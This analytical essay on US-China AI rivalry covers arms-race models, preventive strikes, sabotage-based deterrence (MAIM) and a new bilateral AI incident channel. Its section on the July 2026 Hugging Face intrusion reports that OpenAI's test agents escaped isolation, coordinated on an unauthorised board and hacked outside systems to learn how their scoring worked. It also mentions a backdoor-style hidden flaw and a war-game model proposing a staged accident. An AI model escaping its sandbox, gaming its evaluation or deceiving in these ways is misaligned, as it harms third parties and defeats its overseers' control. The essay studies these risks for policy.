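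A demonstration of AI can also change how much a rival fears losing. Suppose one state has a public lead of 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If the demonstration raises enmity to 0.9 by convincing both sides that the loser will be at the winner's mercy, the risk rises to 67 percent with the same lead.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. Both states then invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version seems to fit AI better, since developers in both countries test and use powerful models long before anyone has won.

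### Does history fit the model?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an example of increasing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and American governments were much more certain that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly. It carried out the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues' calculations had shown was very unlikely. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the effort, but Germany was not close to building one. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that.

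Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the launch of Sputnik to show what happens when closely matched rivals learn how their capabilities compare. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority but sped it up after the Soviet launch, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race. Neither case is a strong test, because the space race carried little risk of a global disaster, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, and South Africa was hardly a close competitor of the superpowers.

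The model leaves out some of what matters most for signalling, because its states cannot bluff or choose whether to reveal their capabilities. "Disaster" in the model means an accident with the technology, not a war. The model still gives a reason for caution about announcing a narrow lead, but nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before the United States. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence came almost entirely from American companies and commentators. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. But if Beijing comes to believe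 that Washington is racing, it may feel forced to race too. Officials who see losing as intolerable might then accept what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "a double-digit risk of losing control" of the AI.

### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon's commitment problem gives a state that cannot win the race a reason to attack. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why large, fast shifts in power are especially dangerous. A rising state can try to appease its rival with concessions, but it can offer only what it controls now, because the rival cannot rely on its promises about the future.

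Suppose A and B are disputing a prize that produces 100 a year for two years. A war would settle who owns it for good, but each side would lose 20 by fighting. B has a 40 percent chance of winning a war this year, but only 15 percent next year, when A's new AI system will be ready. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60 to B. A can prevent the war by giving B 60 of this year's 100.

If the prize lasts ten years, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 20 = 380 to B. A can give up at most 100 this year. Next year A could expect 0.85 × 900 − 20 = 745 from a war over the remaining nine years, so it would leave B at most 155. Peace is therefore worth at most 255 to B, and B attacks even though both sides know all the facts. B could have reason to wait if the war cost the two sides at least 165 in total instead of 40, or if B's chance of winning fell more slowly. If that chance fell only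 to 37.5 percent next year, peace could be worth up to 457.5 to B.

A *decisive strategic advantage* would be the extreme version of this problem. B's chance of winning would fall close to zero and stay there, so no payment now could make up for the loss. It is doubtful that AI could produce such an advantage. Patell and Guest point out that its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. That would be hard if the rival had nuclear weapons. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, even an ingenious attack on a nuclear arsenal would probably leave some weapons usable, potentially dozens. Whether the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest would also depend on the size of its lead, since a rival one week behind would lose little.

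Powell's explanation leaves open why A would build the system if it knows that doing so will provoke an attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro answer that A may hope to finish before B notices. If B could see everything, the threat of attack would deter A and there would be no war. But if B sees only ambiguous signs, A may take the risk, and B may attack even when A is building nothing. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

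B also has to estimate how soon its rival will finish its AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of nuclear proliferation by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who found that estimates of how soon a state will finish its weapon predict preventive war better than the existence of a weapons programme does. A state that boasts about an unfinished AI system may therefore invite an attack while it is still too weak to prevent one. It has more reason to reveal a system that already works.

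### Acting on a false alarm

Suppose B thinks there is a 2 percent chance that A is close to a decisive breakthrough. B's intelligence service then detects a warning sign, such as a laboratory that has suddenly stopped publishing. This sign appears in 80 percent of cases where a breakthrough is near and 10 percent of cases where it is not. In 10,000 such situations, the sign would appear in 160 of the 200 where a breakthrough is near and 980 of the 9,800 where it is not. So when B sees the sign, the chance that a breakthrough is near is 160 out of 1,140, or about 14 percent.

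If a strike is certain to work, it is worthwhile for B when the chance of a breakthrough, multiplied by the loss B fears from it, exceeds the loss from striking. Patell and Guest derive the same rule in an appendix. If the feared loss is ten times the loss from striking, B should strike whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 10 percent. After the warning sign that chance is 14 percent, so B attacks even though the alarm is false 86 percent of the time.

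The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, the strike costs 1 and the feared loss is 10.

| Change to the example | Chance that a breakthrough is near | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost | What the arithmetic favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1.4 | 1 | Striking |
| The strike works only half the time | 14% | 0.7 | 1 | Waiting |
| The strike carries a 5% risk of retaliation that costs 10 | 14% | 1.4 | 1.5 | Waiting |
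| The sign appears in 20% of harmless cases | 7.5% | 0.75 | 1 | Waiting |
| B starts with a 5% estimate | 30% | 3.0 | 1 | Striking |
| B looks for a second, independent sign and finds it | 57% | 5.7 | 1 | Striking |
| B looks for a second sign and does not find it | 3.5% | 0.35 | 1 | Waiting |

A very unreliable warning sign is fairly harmless, because B should ignore it. The most dangerous sign is just reliable enough to act on but still usually wrong. A can also raise B's starting estimate without meaning to. If an impressive demonstration moves that estimate from 2 to 5 percent, a later warning sign becomes much more alarming.

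Looking for a second sign would clear up most false alarms. But the second sign has to be independent of the first, unlike the reports the KGB collected under the RYaN programme, and B must have time to look for it. AI Frontiers warns that rapid progress in AI could leave very little time between the first detectable signs and the breakthrough.

The rule leads to absurd conclusions if B treats the feared loss as almost unlimited. If losing is a thousand times worse than striking, B should attack whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 0.1 percent. By that logic, B should have attacked before it saw any sign of one, and it would always have a reason to attack some rival. But a war between nuclear powers could be as disastrous as the breakthrough, so B has to compare the chance that a strike would prevent one disaster with the chance that it would cause the other. If the chance of a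 breakthrough is 14 percent and a strike works half the time, a strike has a 7 percent chance of preventing disaster. B should not attack if it thinks the chance of causing a nuclear war is higher than that.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous race. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, no state makes a bid for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to disable the attempt before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

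A state could hack a rival's training run, secretly damage a data centre, kill researchers or launch missiles. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across a continent. According to AI Frontiers, proponents of this form of deterrence expect it to arise naturally but think states will have to maintain it. They say states should communicate with each other, watch each other's progress, prepare means of sabotage, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

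Delaney divides the theory into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives his own estimate for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If it does, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (about 60 percent).

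Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They also give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it fairly likely to end in a major confrontation.

The observability objection is that chips, data centres and other outward signs do not show a rival's progress clearly enough for a state to know when to act. AI Frontiers adds that each side's uncertainty may encourage the other to attack. If state A thinks state B will strike as soon as B suspects a breakthrough, A has a reason to strike first, and B knows that A has this reason.

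"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, acknowledges that states need to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one, and expresses hope that AI will eventually help with verification. An article in AI Frontiers replies that those tools do not exist yet and might come too late. Delaney is more optimistic about detection because he expects rapid improvement to take months or years and thinks American laboratories are too insecure to keep it secret from China. But he concedes that even if Beijing knew exactly what a laboratory was doing, it would not know what the resulting AI could do to China.

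Critics also argue that MAIM has no clear red line. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, and a state could expand its training runs in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Delaney collects several replies, drawing partly on a response to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Another is that a state can reveal its red lines gradually, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time for negotiation before doing anything worse.

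The weakness of this second reply is that minor sabotage works best in secret. If an American company cannot tell whether China or a faulty cable stopped its training run, it learns nothing about China's red lines. China could make the message clear by admitting responsibility, but Washington would then be under much more pressure to retaliate.

Another dispute is over whether sabotage would work. The United States could move its AI into fortified underground sites or spread training across many locations, but that would be slow and expensive, and computing power is still concentrated in a few places that are easy to attack. China might not even need to damage a model. Delaney suggests it could claim to have inserted a hidden flaw during training, and the Americans might then be afraid to trust the model with military tasks. China could make this claim even if it were false, but the Americans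 could not safely ignore it unless they could show that the model had no such flaw.

MAIM also requires the leading state to accept being vulnerable. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might oppose the highest level of security at AI laboratories, because rivals need to be able to look inside. But a state that expects sabotage has an incentive to improve its security and make its AI look less capable than it is. If it does, its rivals will find it even harder to tell when they are in danger.

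### Why preventive war may not happen

Most of these arguments assume that leaders take seriously the idea that AI could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues think many will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. Even a worried government might doubt that it could destroy a rival's programme, and trying would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. A government that expects to copy its rival's AI within months also has little reason to fight. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about the risk, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

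Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. Research on arms races in general has mixed results. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Susan Sample, which found that most arms races were associated with a higher probability of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups were not.

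The Cuban Missile Crisis is the main reason to take the risk of war seriously. The United States risked nuclear war to remove missiles from Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if there were clear evidence that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. War could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would add to the existing danger of conflict there, and if the United States and China were already fighting, an attack on data centres would seem much less extreme. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no realistic hope of catching up.

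Cyber sabotage is considerably more likely than missile strikes. States already hack each other routinely, and a hacker can deny responsibility. Because sabotage is deniable and has a smaller downside for the attacker, it is worthwhile even when a breakthrough is much less likely. If the downside for B is a hundredth of the loss it fears, and the sabotage is certain to work, B should act whenever it sees more than a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. In the earlier example, B would act without waiting for a warning sign.

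### Convincing a rival of restraint

Hendrycks and Khoja defend deterrence partly by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust. They ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy.

They identify two problems that make this harder than ordinary reassurance. The first, the *power-shift problem*, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may be trivial once that government has overwhelming power. If the United States would lose 50 in trade and reputation by breaking a promise but gain 1,000 by dominating its rivals, its promise is worthless. The penalty may also shrink, because a country that AI has made very rich cares less about lost trade, and weaker states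 may no longer be able to punish it. In their model, tying hands prevents an attack only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain. A penalty that large would restrain an aggressive government, but rivals could not tell from it whether a government was aggressive to begin with.

The *type-shift problem* is that a government's intentions may change. A sincere president may leave office, or may find unlimited power tempting once it is within reach. If a restrained government has a 3 percent chance of becoming aggressive each year, it has a 14 percent chance of doing so within five years. In the false-alarm example, a chance that high was enough to justify an attack.

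The most reliable solution would be for the United States to make itself unable to dominate other countries, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It could do this by building AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to use them against other countries even when ordered to. But developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably, and the guarantee would be as hard to verify as any other claim about the limits of what an AI system can do. A model limited in this way might also still help invent a new weapon or build a successor without the same limits.

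Other proposals are even more speculative. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build *active shields*, weapons that work only after an enemy attacks. But it would then have a reason to make the weapons register a false attack, and its enemies would have a reason to make them miss a real one. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything so drastic today. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a country after it had gained a decisive advantage, but he points out that such a country might leave its rivals alone anyway, because crushing them might not be worth it.

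A rival is easier to reassure when it is unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose it would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the United States would gain such an advantage and abuse it. If the rival is sure that the United States is about to gain the advantage, the United States has to convince it that the chance of abuse is below 10 percent. But if the rival thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the chance of abuse only has to be below 40 percent. Modest measures might achieve that, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force or appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. These measures might only need to work for a few years if the rival expects to catch up by then.

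American efforts to impress a rival with AI could therefore undermine simultaneous efforts to reassure it. Once the rival stopped doubting American capabilities, Washington would have to prove much more about its intentions. Signals of restraint can have the same effect. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for weapons developed with AI might lead rivals to conclude that such weapons were on the way.

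## Crisis channels and the notification of AI incidents

A government that has only hours to correct a rival's mistake about its AI can usually do little more than send a message. In Fearon's model, a message has no effect if the sender faces the same loss, or none, whether it is true or false. Political scientists call such messages *cheap talk*. In September 2026 the United States and China nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents. No use of it is on public record yet, so the evidence on whether it could work comes from theory, older hotlines and one well-documented break-in by AI agents.

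### When words alone are informative

Fearon's result assumes that the other side can respond to an announcement only by changing its demands. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), the political scientist Robert Trager considers that a threatened state may also arm, look for allies or attack first, all of which hurt the state that made the threat. A private threat can then be informative even though it consists only of words, because a state that cares little about the issue will not want to provoke such a reaction.

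Suppose state A privately tells state B that it will fight over an island. Half the time B gives way, and half the time B arms and finds new allies, which leaves A worse off by 4. If the island is worth 10 to A, making the threat gains A 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4). If the island is worth only 2, the threat loses A 1 on average, so A keeps quiet. B can infer from the threat that A cares about the island. If B's reaction would set A back by only 1, A would make the threat in both cases and B would learn nothing from it. By this logic, two states that are already arming against each other as fast as they can have less to learn from each other's threats.

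Trager's argument is about resolve, and it works less well for AI capability. If state A claims that its AI can break into state B's power grid, B will probably repair its networks. A then loses part of its advantage if the claim was true, and nothing if it was a bluff. A signal separates honest states from bluffers only when lying hurts a state more than telling the truth, and here the reverse is true.

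Cheap talk can also be informative when the sender has no reason to lie. If a laboratory's AI agent is loose in a foreign network and the laboratory wants it stopped, both governments gain if the laboratory's government tells the other which connection to block. But their interests sometimes conflict. A state whose agent broke in by accident wants the victim to believe it was an accident, and so does a state that attacked on purpose and needs more time. The victim therefore can't tell from that claim alone whether the attack was deliberate.

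### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments agreed in November 2023 that they needed formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

Accounts differ on why. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides for staffing the talks with generalists from diplomatic and national security offices. It says that technical expertise was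 "sorely lacking" and that the channel did not survive the change of American administration.

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that several Chinese technology and planning agencies took part in supporting roles. It suggests that Beijing saw the dialogue as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The disagreement about who brought the experts is hard to settle from outside, but the two governments seem to have had different expectations of the meeting.

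In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither side's policy depended on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce the policy. The announcement was a weak signal, because neither side gave anything up and neither could check the other's command systems. It could still be sincere, because few leaders want to hand nuclear decisions to a machine.

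Contacts resumed in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing a few weeks after the Mythos disclosure had alarmed both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the two countries would hold an intergovernmental dialogue. According to Asia Society, China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States issued no matching statement.

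### One agreement in two texts

On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end and does not mention the proposal. Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told ThePrint that the Chinese side worried about whether Washington regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis.

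Xi accepted the idea during his state visit to Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) places AI seventh. The White House's list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its wording on AI appears in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

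| Point | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "SI Dialogue", for "super intelligence" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |
| Terminology | No mention of any agreed term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |

The terms are closer in meaning than they look, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers, however, reserve the word for AI that does not exist yet. A government could therefore use the American wording as an excuse not to report a break-in by an ordinary AI agent.

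The Chinese list also includes a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI break-in at a military site might fall under either channel, and each side might wait for a message on the channel the other was not using.

### The November meetings

In a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 16 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later.

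After the meeting, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Bessent also described its scope in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), applying it first to "any military decisions" and then only to the launch of a "major military operation". An automated strike on a hacker's server could violate the first version but not the second. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but did not specifically mention the armed forces.

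The promised round of the AI dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that the two governments had confirmed November 27 as its date. On November 24, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the round as due that month. A non-exhaustive search of news coverage did not establish whether it took place or what was decided.

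### What the channel still lacks

The most detailed list of unsettled questions comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the two governments still had to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what happens if one side does not report.

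The first problem is deciding what counts as an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship would be another hard case, because the AI involved never interacted with a Chinese computer. It is also unclear how severe an incident must be, since Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents and the Chinese text has no such qualifier.

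Neither government has said publicly who would answer a notification from the other. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* credits Bessent and He with creating the dialogue in which the two countries can notify each other. They talk regularly, which is an advantage, but they are economic officials. Asia Society points out that Bessent has a small staff and that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI. The American government's best testers work at CAISI, which cannot order a company to do anything. In China, the foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate but cannot direct the military or the security services. The country's main AI safety body is a network of institutes that does not test models itself.

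The most serious communication gap may be between AI companies and their own governments. The first people to know that an agent has escaped will probably work at one of these companies, and the agreement does not oblige them to tell anyone. Domestic rules may not require reports soon enough to fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. An official in Washington could therefore deny an intrusion in good faith while the company was still investigating it.

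Experts disagree about how much of this the two governments can settle. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants them to define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander think that asks too much at this stage. They would start with regular meetings of technical experts and perhaps a commitment to make contact in urgent situations. This narrower plan is more likely to survive a period of poor relations, and the experts would know whom to call. But a message between these experts would not help much if the leaders deciding how to retaliate did not know who they were.

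### The Hugging Face intrusion

Something close to the feared incident happened in July 2026, though without the international crisis. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them that day.

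For a week after the attack, the company whose agents were responsible had not identified them. A full public explanation came only on August 26, more than six weeks after the intrusion began, when OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

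Both companies were American, no government had to approve what they told each other, and nobody was preparing for war. In a confrontation between states, investigators would work faster, but lawyers and intelligence agencies would have more reasons to withhold the findings. An attribution on the ninth day would have come after most of the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis had passed.

The sequence of events also suggests that states should be able to use an incident channel to ask about incidents as well as to report their own. The victim knew about the break-in before the laboratory knew it was responsible. A rule that requires states to report their own incidents has no effect until they discover them, whereas a victim can ask on the first day whether the other state is responsible.

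The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar incident was not deliberate.

### Accident, attack or demonstration

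Suppose the United States and China are in a confrontation over Taiwan, and AI agents from an American laboratory break into the computers of a large Chinese port. Chinese investigators see hundreds of programs sharing information and dividing up the work. They could interpret this in at least three ways.

An intrusion by AI agents could be an accident, as at Hugging Face. In that case the agents' choice of targets should look odd militarily, and they may keep going after an attacker would have stopped. It could be an attack, in which case investigators would expect to find hidden access, for later use, in systems that matter for moving troops. Or it could be a demonstration meant to show Beijing what American AI can do. A demonstrator would probably do little damage, choose a significant moment and make sure that somebody noticed.

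These clues are weaker than they seem. An agent that has learned to hack may hide its tracks because successful hackers do, and a port has military uses even if the intruder was looking for something else. The coordination is especially misleading, because an analyst who sees 700 attackers working together will look for the organisation that commands them. That analyst would feel insulted by the true explanation, that the agents were trying to find out how someone was marking their test.

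The table sets out what an American message would need to contain to be useful.

| Fact | Who is likely to have it | Can China check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines the agents entered, and when | The laboratory, and partly the port | Yes, against the port's own records |
| Whether the agents are still running | The laboratory | Partly, by seeing whether activity stops at the announced time |
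| What they changed or left behind | The laboratory, and partly the port | Partly, by searching the machines |
| What they copied, and who has it now | The laboratory, perhaps American intelligence | Only the copying, if the port's records show it |
| What task the agents had | The laboratory | Only with access to the laboratory's records |
| Whether any official ordered or exploited the break-in | The American government | Hardly at all |

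China can check only facts about what happened, but its decision about retaliation depends mostly on the last row of the table. The checkable facts still help, because an attacker would be reluctant to supply them. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate. If an innocent government would always send a bare statement that it was an accident, and a guilty government would send one 80 percent of the time, receiving that statement would lower the estimate only to about 26 percent.

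Washington could send a list of every machine the agents entered, including some that the Chinese investigators had missed. An innocent government might manage this within two days in 70 percent of cases, and a guilty one might be willing to in 10 percent. The estimated probability that Washington is guilty then falls to about 6 percent if the list arrives in that time and rises to 56 percent if it doesn't. An innocent government whose laboratory is slow with its logs will therefore look guilty. A guilty one can also send a partial list that leaves out its best means of access, so the Chinese investigators would have to keep searching even after they received a list.

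Existing techniques could supply some of the missing evidence. A laboratory that routinely published hashes of its agents' logs could later prove that nobody had rewritten them after the break-in, though not that they were complete or accurate to begin with. Neither the hashes nor the logs would show what an intelligence officer said to the laboratory's director.

Even after a perfect explanation, Beijing would know that the agents had got into one well-defended port and could probably get into others. An accident can therefore put pressure on a rival just as a deliberate demonstration would. Because an unscrupulous government could stage an "accident" for this purpose, a suspicious rival has reason to doubt the apology. The idea of staging an accident also appeared in the output of one of the language models in Payne's war games.

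### Lies, unanswered calls and secrets

Sceptics can object that a government planning an attack will use the channel to lie. The Cold War hotline offers evidence on both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, which carried text rather than voice, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the United States launched aircraft from a carrier. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to the ship's aid and were not joining the war. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow had some means of checking where the planes went.

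In December 1979, President Carter used the line to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops in. Carter said publicly that this was false and that his opinion of the Soviets had changed drastically. The lie therefore damaged the Soviets' standing with Carter, but that damage would not stop an invasion already under way. The two cases suggest that a channel is most useful for messages the receiver can soon check against other evidence, and an intrusion at least leaves records to check.

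A rival may also fail to answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two countries agreed to set up a defence telephone line in 2008. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated President Biden's Asia policy, said in 2021 that such lines had rung for hours in an empty room when Americans tried them. In February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.

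Some of this silence may come from officials waiting for permission to speak, but some appears to be policy. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022 to protest against House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Chinese analysts have also argued that crisis lines encourage American forces to operate near China by making it safer to do so. A state that holds this view may want its rival to worry about what would happen if a crisis call went unanswered.

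The same reasoning applies less well to AI agents. Beijing cannot deter an accident by refusing to discuss it, whereas a patrol near the coast is deliberate and Washington can call it off. China also has laboratories whose agents could break into American systems, so it may need Washington to answer its calls too. But both arguments for talking are weakest in a crisis, when each side is most inclined to think that the other's accident was deliberate.

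A clear duty to notify would make silence easier to interpret. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Both sides knew what would trigger that duty, but AI has no equally obvious trigger. The closest precedent, a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents, is less encouraging. When the Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to send a warning about interference in the American election, the Russian reply was reportedly noncommittal.

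The remaining objection is that honest messages give away secrets. A list of the machines that American agents entered would help China find the weaknesses they used, and American intelligence might be exploiting some of those weaknesses too. China's question would in turn show which intrusions its defenders can detect. Even agreeing on a threshold for reporting could be a problem. Washington keeps its benchmark for frontier models classified partly because, as Asia Society explains, a public threshold could reveal what American cyber forces can do.

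Governments can limit these losses by deciding in peacetime what a first message should contain. The victim needs to know the times, the affected machines and how to recognise the agents' activity before it needs to know how they got in. Johnson did roughly this in 1967, when he told Moscow where his planes were going and why, but not what they could do. Unlike Johnson, who knew where his planes were, a government reporting an AI incident may not know where its agents are.
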